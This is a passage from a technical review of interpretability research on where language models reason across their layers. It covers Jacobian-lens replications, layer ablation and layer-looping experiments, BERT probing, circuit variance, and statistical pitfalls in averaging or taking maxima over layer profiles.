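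The ablation result did not reproduce. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the J-space reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for removing an equally large random set of directions. On tasks that should be automatic, removing the random set reduced performance by 42.9%, compared with 17.4% for the J-space.

The swaps were also not always specific. Exchanging "France" for "China" in the same model also changed its answer for the capital of Germany from Berlin to Beijing. In Claude, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed which language the model named but not the language in which it continued a Spanish passage. In the smaller models, the same swap also changed the continuation to French.

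*JLence* attributes these failures to model size, which is possible, but the method also differed. The ablation in Gemma removed the same 40 directions for every input, while Gurnee and colleagues chose ten separately at each token. Performance on easy tasks also fell by 43% under a random control, which suggests that the ablation was strong enough to damage the model generally. Such damage would hide any selective effect, so the result leaves open whether smaller models have a similar J-space. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on the much older GPT-2.

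In a later paper, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across tokens and have similar effects in different contexts. They take no position on whether these directions form a workspace.

Their result supports the worry that the method shapes some of the evidence. One of the four measures of the band is how long a word persists across tokens, which is close to something the lens already favours. Gurnee and colleagues also found that MLPs in the band amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. They took this as a sign that many components read from the J-space, but a lens that selects for growth would be expected to find such vectors. The success of the swaps is harder to explain this way, because swapping directions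 that merely grow wouldn't change the model's answer from eight legs, for a spider, to six, for an ant.

The abrupt switch between blended concepts may not be specific to a workspace either. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) measured how abrupt the switch is in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same layers several times. The switch took up 0.55 of the range in the original model and 0.20 in a version trained for reasoning. It was more abrupt in a scrambled control, where it took up 0.24 and 0.12 of the range, respectively.

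Other researchers have tried to improve the lens by averaging less. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) keeps only the pairs of positions with the strongest effects and treats the rest as noise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and calculates a separate matrix for each cluster.

### Shorter windows inside the band

The band runs from 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which is 54% of its layers. That is far too wide to count as a narrow reasoning window. The band mostly describes where concepts are readable, and a single concept may affect the answer in only a small part of it.

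The clearest example is a calculation in Opus 4.5. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 first at around 71% of depth, 42 at around 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. The team then checked these depths without the lens. They averaged the model's states over many prompts in which the first result was 21, and over many in which it was a different number, then added the difference between the two averages to the state at a single layer. This patch changed the answer to match the new number when applied at around 71% of depth, but had no effect in lower or higher layers. Similar patches worked for 42 at around 79% and for 49 only in the last few layers.

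Each number therefore mattered only in a short stretch of a much longer readable band. The sampled layers are four percentage points apart, so only one sampled layer separates the stretches at 71% and 79%, and their exact widths are unknown. But the patches and the lens give the same order, which is the one the calculation requires. This result comes from one expression in one model, so other calculations may use different depths.

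The same concept can also play different roles in different parts of the band. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector at 75–92% of depth made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it at 38–54% hardly affected naming, but made the model say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Results across 63 such items suggest that the lower part of the band helps the model hold back a word and the upper part helps it say the word.

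Combining readings from several layers can make the J-space look fuller than it is at any one depth. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were readable somewhere in the band at any moment, but only one or two were readable at 79% of depth. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article with its own test, also found a short stretch in an open model, Gemma-3-4B. When it applied the lens to the phrase "the animal that spins webs has", the spider concept ranked first only at layers 22–24 of 34 (65–71% of depth), before words such as "legs" replaced it. The article didn't patch the model, so it is unclear whether the concept also stopped affecting the model's output at that point.

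The lens can find such windows only within the band, but models can also compute outside it. In the experiments on factual recall, MLPs in other models added information about a subject well before 38% of depth. Even for the calculation above, Sonnet 4.5 apparently adds 4 and 17 outside the J-space and makes only the result available there. When the team traced the calculation in that model, replacing either number in the J-space had almost no effect on the answer, but replacing their sum, 21, changed it.

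## Removing layers and running them twice

Activation patching changes the content at a chosen position and leaves the layers as they are. Some researchers instead change the layers, by removing a whole layer or making the model run some layers twice, which affects every token. These experiments test whether the model needs a layer's attention and MLP, regardless of the content passing through them.

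Patching and removing a layer can give different results without either method being wrong. Above a handover, patching a number at its original position has no effect, but the model may still need those layers for the calculation. Patching can also have a strong effect at a layer the model could do without, because the patched state includes everything from the layers below.

Removing a layer also removes everything else that layer does, so a drop in accuracy is evidence about reasoning only if the model can still do other things, such as write coherent sentences.

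### Maths without one layer

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set all the layer's attention and MLP weights to zero, so that it added nothing to the residual stream. They tested each modified model on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, the 500 problems of MATH500, which are harder, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

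On maths, a few layers mattered far more than the rest:

| Model | Critical layer | Depth | Component responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 of 28 | 82% | Attention and MLP |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | Attention and MLP |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | Almost only the MLP |

Removing a critical layer cut maths accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drop was only 10–30%, depending on the model. That range presumably excludes the lowest layers, since both models stopped writing coherent text when those layers were removed.

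The Llama result roughly matches the experiments on mental arithmetic, where layer 15 was one of two that moved the numbers to the last token and the calculation came afterwards.

The sample outputs suggest that the critical layers matter more for arithmetic than for reasoning in general. One problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes (the answer is 5). Without layer 23, Qwen's steps were right, but it calculated 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20 / 8 as 4 instead of 2.5, correctly multiplied that by 120 to get 480 minutes, then converted 480 minutes to 96 hours instead of 8. These are only two examples, but in both the steps were sensible and the arithmetic was wrong. Multi-step puzzles without numbers would be a good further test.

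The contrast with trivia may also come partly from the length of the solutions. Suppose removing a layer makes each step fail 20% of the time. The model would then get a five-step problem right 33% of the time and a question that needs one fact right 80% of the time. Length can't easily explain the whole contrast, though, because it predicts smaller dips on TriviaQA at the same layers, and Nepal and colleagues found no critical layers for TriviaQA.

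Nepal and colleagues also compared four versions of each model: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one distilled from a stronger model's reasoning, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers were critical in all four versions and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. They conclude that later training refines a structure that pretraining created. This is good evidence that the critical layers stay in the same place, at least in these two model families. But a layer could stay critical while its role changes, and removing it wouldn't reveal that.

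To explore why these layers matter, the team sorted the token states at each layer into clusters and compared them with the clusters at the first layer. Their measure was normalised mutual information:

NMI = 2 × I / (H₁ + H₂)

Here I is the information that the two groupings share, and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. On a text made of 14 maths problems, the score fell sharply around layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, ranges that include the critical layers. On a text of trivia questions, it hardly fell. Nepal and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It uses one text per task, and the trivia text contains fewer kinds of token, which could explain the flat score.

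### Separate layers for recall and reasoning

A more ambitious claim is that recall and reasoning depend on different parts of the model. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, using 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. They looked for layers, attention heads and MLP neurons whose activity at the last token differed between the two kinds of prompt, then disabled those they found.

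| Disabled components | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

We would expect this pattern if the two abilities were partly separate. But with 30 prompts, a 15% drop is only four or five answers. A 2% drop is less than one, so the figures are presumably averages over repeated runs.

The evidence about layers is much weaker. Fartale and colleagues write that early layers handle recall and later layers (17–27 of 28) handle reasoning. But they list only layers 1, 2 and 18 as consistently specialised for reasoning, while the layers they list for recall range from 3 to 25. Neither list includes layer 23, which Nepal and colleagues found critical for maths in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fartale and colleagues' abstract also mentions Llama 3 and Mistral, but their methods section describes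 only the Qwen model.

The prompts may be part of the problem. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" In the matching reasoning question, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. The second question is longer and contains all the facts needed to answer it. If a layer responds differently to the two, the cause might be the length of the prompt or whether the answer is in the text.

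### When later layers make up for the loss

A layer may do a lot even if removing it causes only a small drop in performance. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind removed attention layers during factual recall and found that a later layer often compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows severed heads.

Suppose layer 20 normally adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and layer 24 adds 1. When a researcher removes layer 20, layer 24 adds 3 instead. The logit falls by only 1, so layer 20 appears to contribute a third of what it normally does. McGrath and colleagues also found late MLPs that lower the score of the model's favoured answer. If those MLPs lower it by less after the removal, that also hides some of the loss.

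The flat profile on TriviaQA could therefore mean that other layers can make up for the loss of any one layer. That would fit the earlier finding that, for most facts, a second set of layers is enough to recall them. On maths, the large drops show that the remaining layers couldn't compensate. Qwen's layer 23 has only four layers above it that could make up for its removal, but removing layers even closer to the top caused smaller drops, so position alone doesn't explain the result.

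A researcher can check for compensation in two ways. One is to remove two layers together and see whether performance drops by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. The other is to remove one layer while holding the outputs of all later layers at their normal values, which shows what the removed layer contributed directly.

### A block of seven layers, run twice

In 2024, David Noel Ng repeated layers instead of removing them, making a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B run a block of seven middle layers twice. After the seventh layer, the model returns to the first layer of the block and runs all seven again with the same weights before continuing to the later layers. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) reports that the modified model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks.

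The model's description, *RYS XLarge*, gives an average improvement of 2.61%. The score rose by 17.72% on MuSR, which tests inference over long stories, and by 8.16% on the hardest level of a maths benchmark. It fell by 2.05% on an instruction-following test. In his summary on the forum Hacker News, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), Ng mistakenly says that all six scores improved.

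Ng also found that repeating one layer did nothing and that repeating too many made the model worse. Ng thinks this is because the block is a circuit, a series of steps that works only as a whole.

The follow-up experiments weaken that explanation. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng used 16 maths questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations to search for the best layers to repeat in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, then retested 397 candidates on 120 maths questions and 139 social ones. Repeating layer 33 alone (52% of depth) raised the maths score by 0.018 and the social score by 0.095, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating all eight layers from 26 to 33 (41–52%) raised them by 0.028 and 0.101. Layer 33 alone therefore gave 87% of the eight-layer block's combined gain on the two tests, which is hard to reconcile with a routine that needs all its steps.

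Small question sets also make these results unstable. In the first search, no single-layer repeat raised the social score by more than 0.013, but on the larger set, repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095. The maths gain from repeating layer 33 equals about two questions out of 120.

### Keeping the state close to normal

Simply repeating layers often harms a model's performance. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tested every block of layers in Gemma 2-2B by running it three times. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, fell in every case. This is probably because the upper layers were trained on the kind of state that a single pass produces, and further passes push the state away from it.

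Lys and colleagues therefore averaged the state after each pass with the earlier states. They chose the block that performed best on WinoGrande, layers 10–13 of 26 (38–50%), and used it for the other benchmarks. As a control, they replaced the change from the extra passes with random noise of the same size.

| Benchmark | Normal model | Layers 10–13 repeated | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 68.75% | 69.53% | 68.51% |
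| ARC-Challenge | 52.82% | 53.41% | 52.65% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.30% | 80.01% | 79.84% |
| GSM8K | 25.02% | 26.00% | 24.79% |
| HellaSwag | 74.51% | 74.70% | 74.50% |
| MMLU | 53.93% | 54.49% | 53.97% |

Repeating layers beat adding noise on all six benchmarks, so the content of the extra updates seems to matter. But every gain over the normal model is smaller than its margin of error. Comparing the normal model and the one with repeated layers question by question would be a more sensitive test. Llama 3 8B gained on some benchmarks and lost on others.

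Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, used smaller steps. If x is the state before the block and g(x) the state after one normal pass, they repeat this update K times:

x ← x + (g(x) − x) / K

Suppose the state is a single number, 10, and the block normally turns it into 14. If the block runs again on 14, it adds 5, so plain repetition gives 19. With K = 2, each step adds half of the block's update, so the first step gives 12. The full update from 12 would be 4.5, so the second step adds 2.25 and gives 14.25. This is close to 14, the value the upper layers normally receive. The main recipe also mixes this result with the normal output, which brings it even closer to 14.

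The theory behind this is that a block takes one large step along a curve, and that several small steps should follow the curve more precisely. But standard methods that follow a curve even more accurately did worse, by 0.65 to 0.92 points in Qwen3-1.7B. That counts against the theory, and Chen and colleagues say the block doesn't behave like a smooth curve.

Repeating four middle layers raised the average score across 16 tasks by 0.22 points in Qwen3-0.6B, 0.55 in the 1.7B model and 0.85 in the 4B model. The largest gain on any single benchmark was 2.64 points, for the instruction-tuned 4B model on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of multiple-choice questions. Gains were generally largest on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

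Chen and colleagues say their recipe needs no tuning for individual tests, but their appendix reports a search through about 720 combinations of model, benchmark and settings, and the blocks of layers in their results differ between benchmarks. Their evidence from Qwen3-30B-A3B is cleaner because they fixed the block in advance (layers 22–24 of 48, or 46–50% of the way through the model). With the small-step rule, accuracy rose by 1.14 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.22 on GPQA's main set, but fell by 1.51 on GPQA's hardest subset.

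### CircuitProbe's early and late blocks

If repeatable blocks are reasoning circuits, one might be able to find them without trying each block. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) proposes two signals for this. The first marks the depth, usually 10–25% of the way up, at which neighbouring layers start to change the state by similar amounts. The second marks layers near the top that change the state unusually strongly. Both locations differ from the middle layers that the other experiments favour.

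Panuganti tested the predictions by repeating blocks without small steps or averaging. In Mistral-7B, repeating the predicted early block raised the score on a reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%. Those percentages would fit a 17-question test on which the model went from 5 right answers to 12. On a broader set of 250 questions, the same model's score fell by 5.6 points.

The evidence for sharp boundaries is similarly weak. In Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning accuracy stayed at 100% with a block at layers 3–6 and fell to 94.1% with one at layers 8–11, a difference of one wrong answer out of 17. Panuganti calls layers 3–6 the method's top early prediction, but the paper's overview of predictions lists layers 6–10 for that model.

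The signals don't seem specific to reasoning either. They pointed to the same starting layer for samples of reasoning problems and of general text, and across four languages. Panuganti takes this as a sign that pretraining fixes where the circuits are. The signals could also reflect a general property of the layers that has little to do with reasoning.

### Loops with a fair comparison

When a looped model gets extra training, any improvement may come from the training rather than the loop. Repeating a block also adds computation, which could be used in other ways. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) separates these effects. It compares each looped model with a twin trained on the same data without the loop, and compares the loop with the best other use of the same amount of computation, such as longer answers.

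Only the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, passed both tests. After a short fine-tune, looping raised its average score on GSM8K and MATH-500 from 44.2% to 48.3%. The 4B and 9B models scored slightly lower with the loop, though neither difference was significant. Looping didn't help them on harder benchmarks either, even though they had room to improve there, with the 9B model beating the 4B model by 6 to 13 points.

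Part of the small model's gain came not from better reasoning steps but from finishing its answer before the token limit more often when looped. A rule that stops the reasoning in time and makes the model answer raised the unlooped model from 44% to 54%. With the rule applied to both models at equal computation, the looped model still scored higher, 57.3% to 54.8%. On GSM8K problems that both models finished without the rule, the looped model was right 79.1% of the time and the unlooped one 75.6%, so finishing more often doesn't explain the whole gain.

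Looping layers without training also gave mixed results. In Qwen3-8B, the best loops improved scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, but in the 1.7B and 14B models the changes were small and mostly not significant. Simply repeating seven layers in the 8B model cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.3% to 54.0%.

Some trained loops work. Sukthanker and Cameron cite a project that trained Qwen3-1.7B with a loop on 60 to 84 billion tokens. The looped model did better than the same model trained further without a loop, but worse than a larger base model.

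The effect of model size is inconsistent across these experiments:

| Source | Type of loop | Change in points, by model size |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Small steps, no training | 0.6B: +0.22; 1.7B: +0.55; 4B: +0.85 |
| Panuganti | Plain repetition, no training | 0.5B: +2.4; 1.5B: +0.4; 3B: +4.8; 7B: −1.6 |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Plain repetition, short training | 0.8B: +4.1; 4B: −0.4; 9B: −0.6 |

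Panuganti's row comes from 250 questions per model, so the gain of 0.4 points is one extra right answer. Ng's gains in models with 27 and 72 billion parameters also don't fit the idea that only small models benefit.

### A reasoning routine or small compatible updates

Ng's circuit explanation is that the block contains a reasoning routine, and that running the block twice gives the model another chance to carry out the routine. Alternatively, middle layers may make small updates in a common format, so the model tolerates an extra one and sometimes ends up with a slightly better state.

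Ng's own work includes some evidence for a common format, from a test of only four sentences in Qwen3.5-27B. Across much of the middle of the model, sentences with the same content in English and Chinese had more similar states than sentences with different content in the same language. Ng argues that a layer working in such a format can accept its own output as input.

Most of the other evidence also favours compatible updates. Chen and colleagues tried repeating 16 four-layer blocks in Qwen3-4B, and 13 gave a gain. Those 13 were spread from 19% to 83% of the model's depth. If the layers carried out a routine with fixed steps, the gain should depend much more on where the repetition begins. The small-step method also leaves the state close to where it would be after one pass, which doesn't look like a second round of reasoning.

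But tolerance explains only why repetition does little harm. It doesn't explain a gain, and the noise control suggests that what the layers compute the second time does matter. Some changes to the experiment would help separate the explanations:

- **Move the block by one or two layers.** If it is a routine, most of the gain should disappear.
- **Change the order of the layers in the second pass.** A routine should fail, while small independent updates should mostly survive.
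- **Enlarge the block's first update and skip the second pass.** If this works as well, the model didn't need to compute anything twice.
- **Compare questions with one step and with several.** A reasoning routine should help mainly with the second kind.

Sukthanker and Cameron ran a version of the first test by repeating a seven-layer block at different positions in Qwen3-8B. Repeating blocks that started in the first seven layers broke the model, repeating those that started at layers 8–16 of 36 (22–44%) helped, and repeating later ones had no effect or made it worse. That is a fairly broad range of starting points for a single routine. After a short training run with the loop, the chosen block was no longer clearly better on the main benchmarks than blocks at other positions or a random arrangement.

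Each of these tests needs fresh questions, because someone who tries many blocks and reports the best one will usually find a gain by luck. For example, Chen and colleagues found two blocks that gained 1.33 and 0.92 points on the 16 tasks used for the search but lost 1.21 and 1.38 points on MMLU. Sukthanker and Cameron avoided this problem in their searches by scoring blocks on how well the model predicted a larger Qwen model's reasoning, code and chat responses, without using any test answers.

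A loop can improve the prediction score just by making the model less confident, so comparisons need to correct for confidence. In Qwen3-1.7B, one loop cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 17.1%, but lowering the unlooped model's confidence cut it by 27.4%. With confidence adjusted in both, the looped model was 12.2% worse. Searches that corrected for this still selected blocks centred at about 47% of depth, so the preference for middle layers probably doesn't come only from choosing the blocks that scored best on the test questions.

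## Whether averages hide narrow windows

An average over layers can't be turned back into a layer profile. For example, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues ran a pilot on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has 24 layers, using the problem (23 + 17) × 3 with the worked steps already in the prompt. The item's CMI had a mean of 0.080 over the layers and a maximum of 1.0.

Very different profiles can have a mean of about 0.08. The mean across 24 layers is 0.083 whether two layers score 1.0 and the rest score 0, or every layer scores 0.083. The maximum rules out the flat profile here, so Sathyanarayanan and colleagues are right that a low mean doesn't exclude a strong effect in a few layers.

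But the maximum isn't very informative either. Four of the eight pilot items reached a maximum of 1.0, but their means ranged from 0.080 to 0.564. The item with the highest mean must have scored above zero in at least 14 layers, so the same maximum can occur with a narrow band of layers or with more than half the stack. A very small drop can also produce a score of 1.0. Before any patch, the model gave the answer "120" a probability below one in a billion, even though the prompt contains it twice, so a further drop is hard to interpret as evidence about the written steps.

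### The centre of gravity in BERT

Researchers had a similar problem with BERT, a model from Google that learned to fill in masked words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained a classifier for each of eight labelling tasks, such as identifying a word's part of speech. Each classifier read a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights during training. The team then summarised each task by one number:

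centre of gravity = sum over all layers of (layer number × weight)

The weights add up to 1. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, parts of speech came lowest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software handled these tasks in roughly the same order.

A centre of 12 could mean that layer 12 has all the weight, that layers 2 and 22 have half each, or that every layer has the same weight. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how uneven the weights were. For syntactic tasks, the weights were mostly concentrated in a few layers, but for two of the semantic tasks they were nearly uniform, so the centre is a poor guide to which layers matter for those two. The gain from letting the classifier read one more layer was often largest in layers 1–7, while the weights were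 concentrated in layers 9–20.

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, later pointed out that the centre matches the peak only if the weights are roughly bell-shaped. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found that the weights also depend on the length of the vectors. If one layer's vectors are ten times shorter than another's, its weight must be ten times as large for it to contribute equally. In the related model XLNet, the starting vectors are far shorter than the later ones, so a large weight on them doesn't show that they contain more information.

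Fayyaz and colleagues avoided this by probing each layer separately and scoring how compactly the probe could encode the right labels. By this measure, linguistic information was concentrated in lower layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in higher layers in ELECTRA. But they still reported a centre of gravity, weighted by these scores. Layers with no useful information score 1 rather than 0, so they pull the centre towards the middle of the stack. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports that researchers have largely abandoned this kind of layer-by-layer attribution because earlier methods couldn't disentangle their results.

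### Peaks that move between prompts

Averaging over prompts can turn sharp peaks into a plateau. Suppose five prompts each have an effect of 1.0 at one layer and zero at the rest, with the first prompt's effect at layer 10, the second's at layer 11, and so on up to layer 14. The average is 0.2 at each of those five layers. It would be the same if every prompt had an effect of 0.2 at all five, so someone who saw only the average might report a five-layer window that no prompt has.

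Peaks move with the input. In the experiments on factual recall, tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording. Tenney and colleagues also found that their order of tasks held on average but not in every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT first labelled Toronto as a place, and switched to an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying Toronto as the thing someone had "smoked".

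A single task can also mix several profiles. De Vries and colleagues probed a Dutch BERT model and a multilingual one for parts of speech, and overall accuracy peaked in layers 5–9 of 12. But accuracy was high early for nouns, kept improving for longer for verbs, and fell in the upper layers for adjectives and adverbs. These differences come from the 15% of words that at least one of the 26 probes misclassified.

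### Circuits found on separate groups of inputs

Differences between prompts also affect the search for circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that are enough to do a task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts from the same task was often about half the mean.

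They then resampled their data 100 times and used faster approximate methods to search for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, where overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.799.

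Some of this variation is sampling noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models became more stable with more samples. But *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately.

Two circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by finding circuits on one group of inputs and scoring them on the others. Each prompt listed five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model had to give the target next. Four groups each used words from a single band of frequency in the training data, from rarer to very common, and a fifth group mixed the bands. With three datasets per group and five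 Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

To test whether their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. They kept the six models in which separate ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components.

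| | Pythia-1.4b, word frequency | Small models, two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same group | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap, different groups | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy on own group | 88% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on another group | 86% | 57.7% |

In Pythia-1.4b, repeating the search on the same band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did. The circuits also worked nearly as well on other bands as on their own. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections unique to one group to those common to all five, accuracy rose by 76 points on that group and by 73 on the others. So the "unique" connections were useful for every group, and the search probably picked them from several that would have worked. With two different rules, both the overlap and the accuracy fell sharply, so the method can detect at least some real differences.

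This is good evidence that a difference between circuits isn't enough to show a difference in mechanism, but it has gaps. The search kept or removed each connection at all token positions together, so it could miss differences in the positions at which the model uses a connection. Circuits also transferred unevenly in Pythia-1.4b. Those from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while those from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. This may be because the circuits for rarer words were larger.

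The result may not generalise to other kinds of variation either. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices such as the ablation method and the metric, and found circuits in GPT-2 small that differed considerably in function as well as structure. That study covers one model and one task.

Word frequency did affect depth. Across the five models, the logit lens's top prediction settled on the final one 61–72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78–90% for rare ones. The model may be doing the same computation for both groups and finishing it later for rare words, but an average over both would suggest one wide band.

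### Averages that flatten or reverse a trend

Averaging over token positions can completely hide a shift in influence from one position to another. Suppose that patching at a number's position has an effect of 1.0 at layer 5, 0.5 at layer 15 and 0 at layer 25, while patching at the last position has effects of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 at those layers. The average over the two positions is 0.5 at all three layers.

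An average can also reverse a comparison if the two sides contain different mixtures. Here is an invented example with two reasoning texts, where the effect is the average for each kind of token:

| | Number tokens | Other tokens | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 8 tokens, effect 0.50 | 2 tokens, effect 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Long text | 8 tokens, effect 0.60 | 72 tokens, effect 0.06 | 0.11 |

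The long text has a larger effect for both kinds of token, but its average is much lower because most of its tokens are unimportant. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It can also occur when researchers compare models on different mixtures of tasks, for instance because they keep only the questions each model answers correctly.

Pooling models causes similar problems. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the correlation between a circuit's size and the share of its connections that appear in all five groups. It was 0.96 when they pooled the five models, but averaged 0.01 within single models. Jia and Mu found a link between harder tasks and spreading errors within Gemma and Llama, but mostly not between Gemma and the less accurate DeepSeek model.

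Averaging isn't always a flaw, since some methods, such as the Jacobian lens, depend on it.

### The highest of 24 layers

Reporting the maximum instead of the mean creates the opposite problem, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high even if no layer matters. Patching the same prompt twice gives the same result, but the scores can still be noisy because a patch can have small effects unrelated to the reasoning, such as disruption from mismatched text.

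Suppose these effects behave like independent, normally distributed noise at each of 24 layers, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected score of the highest-scoring layer is then 0.19. If we test each layer for significance with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The noise in neighbouring layers is probably correlated, which would make both figures smaller.

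Clipping negative effects to zero makes this worse when researchers average over prompts. The table gives the expected score of the highest-scoring layer in the same example, where no layer has a true effect.

| Prompts averaged | Without clipping | With clipping on each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With one prompt, clipping hardly changes the maximum, because at least one of the 24 scores is almost certainly positive. With many prompts, positive and negative noise would normally cancel, but clipping removes the negative half, so the average at every layer stays near 0.04 however many prompts there are.

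The CMI is even more sensitive to this, because it clips two drops and then takes their ratio. If both drops are noise and each layer has one control patch, there is a one in four chance that the reasoning drop is positive while the control drop is clipped to zero. The score is then exactly 1.0, provided the reasoning drop is above the index's minimum. The chance of this happening in at least one of 24 layers is 1 − 0.75²⁴, or 99.9%, and the mean score over all layers would be about 0.31. Averaging eight independent control patches makes a perfect score rare, but the highest-scoring layer would still usually score above 0.7.

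The pilot's scores don't look like pure noise of this kind, since both trivia questions and one of the logic puzzles scored 0 at every layer. But the arithmetic item's maximum of 1.0 is weak evidence of a window, because noise can easily produce a maximum that high. The item's mean of 0.080 is lower than this noise model predicts.

### How to report a window

It would be most useful to publish the full profile for each prompt in raw effects, such as logit differences or log-probability drops. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note that the CMI's cutoff for tiny effects can make a profile look confined to the top layers even if lower layers have weak effects. The raw drops would show whether this has happened.

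For a summary of how concentrated a profile is, one can calculate an effective number of layers:

effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

A layer's share is its effect divided by the total over all layers. If three layers have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rest have none, the effective number is 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 2.2. The two profiles with the same mean of 0.083 have effective numbers of 2 and 24.

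It is best to calculate the effective number of layers for each prompt as well as for the average profile. In the example with five moving peaks, it is 1 for every prompt but 5 for the average, and this difference reveals that the peaks move. The number doesn't show whether the layers are adjacent or how strong the effects are. It can also make noise look concentrated. For example, 24 layers of clipped noise give an effective number of about 8, so the measure is only meaningful when the total effect is clearly larger than in the controls.

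Researchers can avoid the bias from picking the highest layer by choosing the layer on half of the prompts and measuring its effect on the other half. In the example with unclipped noise, the expected score would fall from 0.19 to 0. Rewordings of the same question need to stay in the same half, or the second half isn't an independent test.

Finally, each effect needs a confidence interval. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, as Méloux and colleagues often found, a 95% interval extends about 23% either side of the mean with 20 prompts and about 42% with eight. These intervals assume that the researcher chose the layer in advance.

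To check how stable a peak's position is, one can resample the prompts and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the choice of the highest layer. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples for circuits, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. Layer profiles have no such threshold yet, but the spread of the peak is still useful. If the peak falls at layers 11–13 in 95 of 100 resamples, its position is fairly well established for that kind of prompt. If it ranges from layer 5 to layer 20, there may still be a narrow window on each prompt, but one can't locate it from the average.
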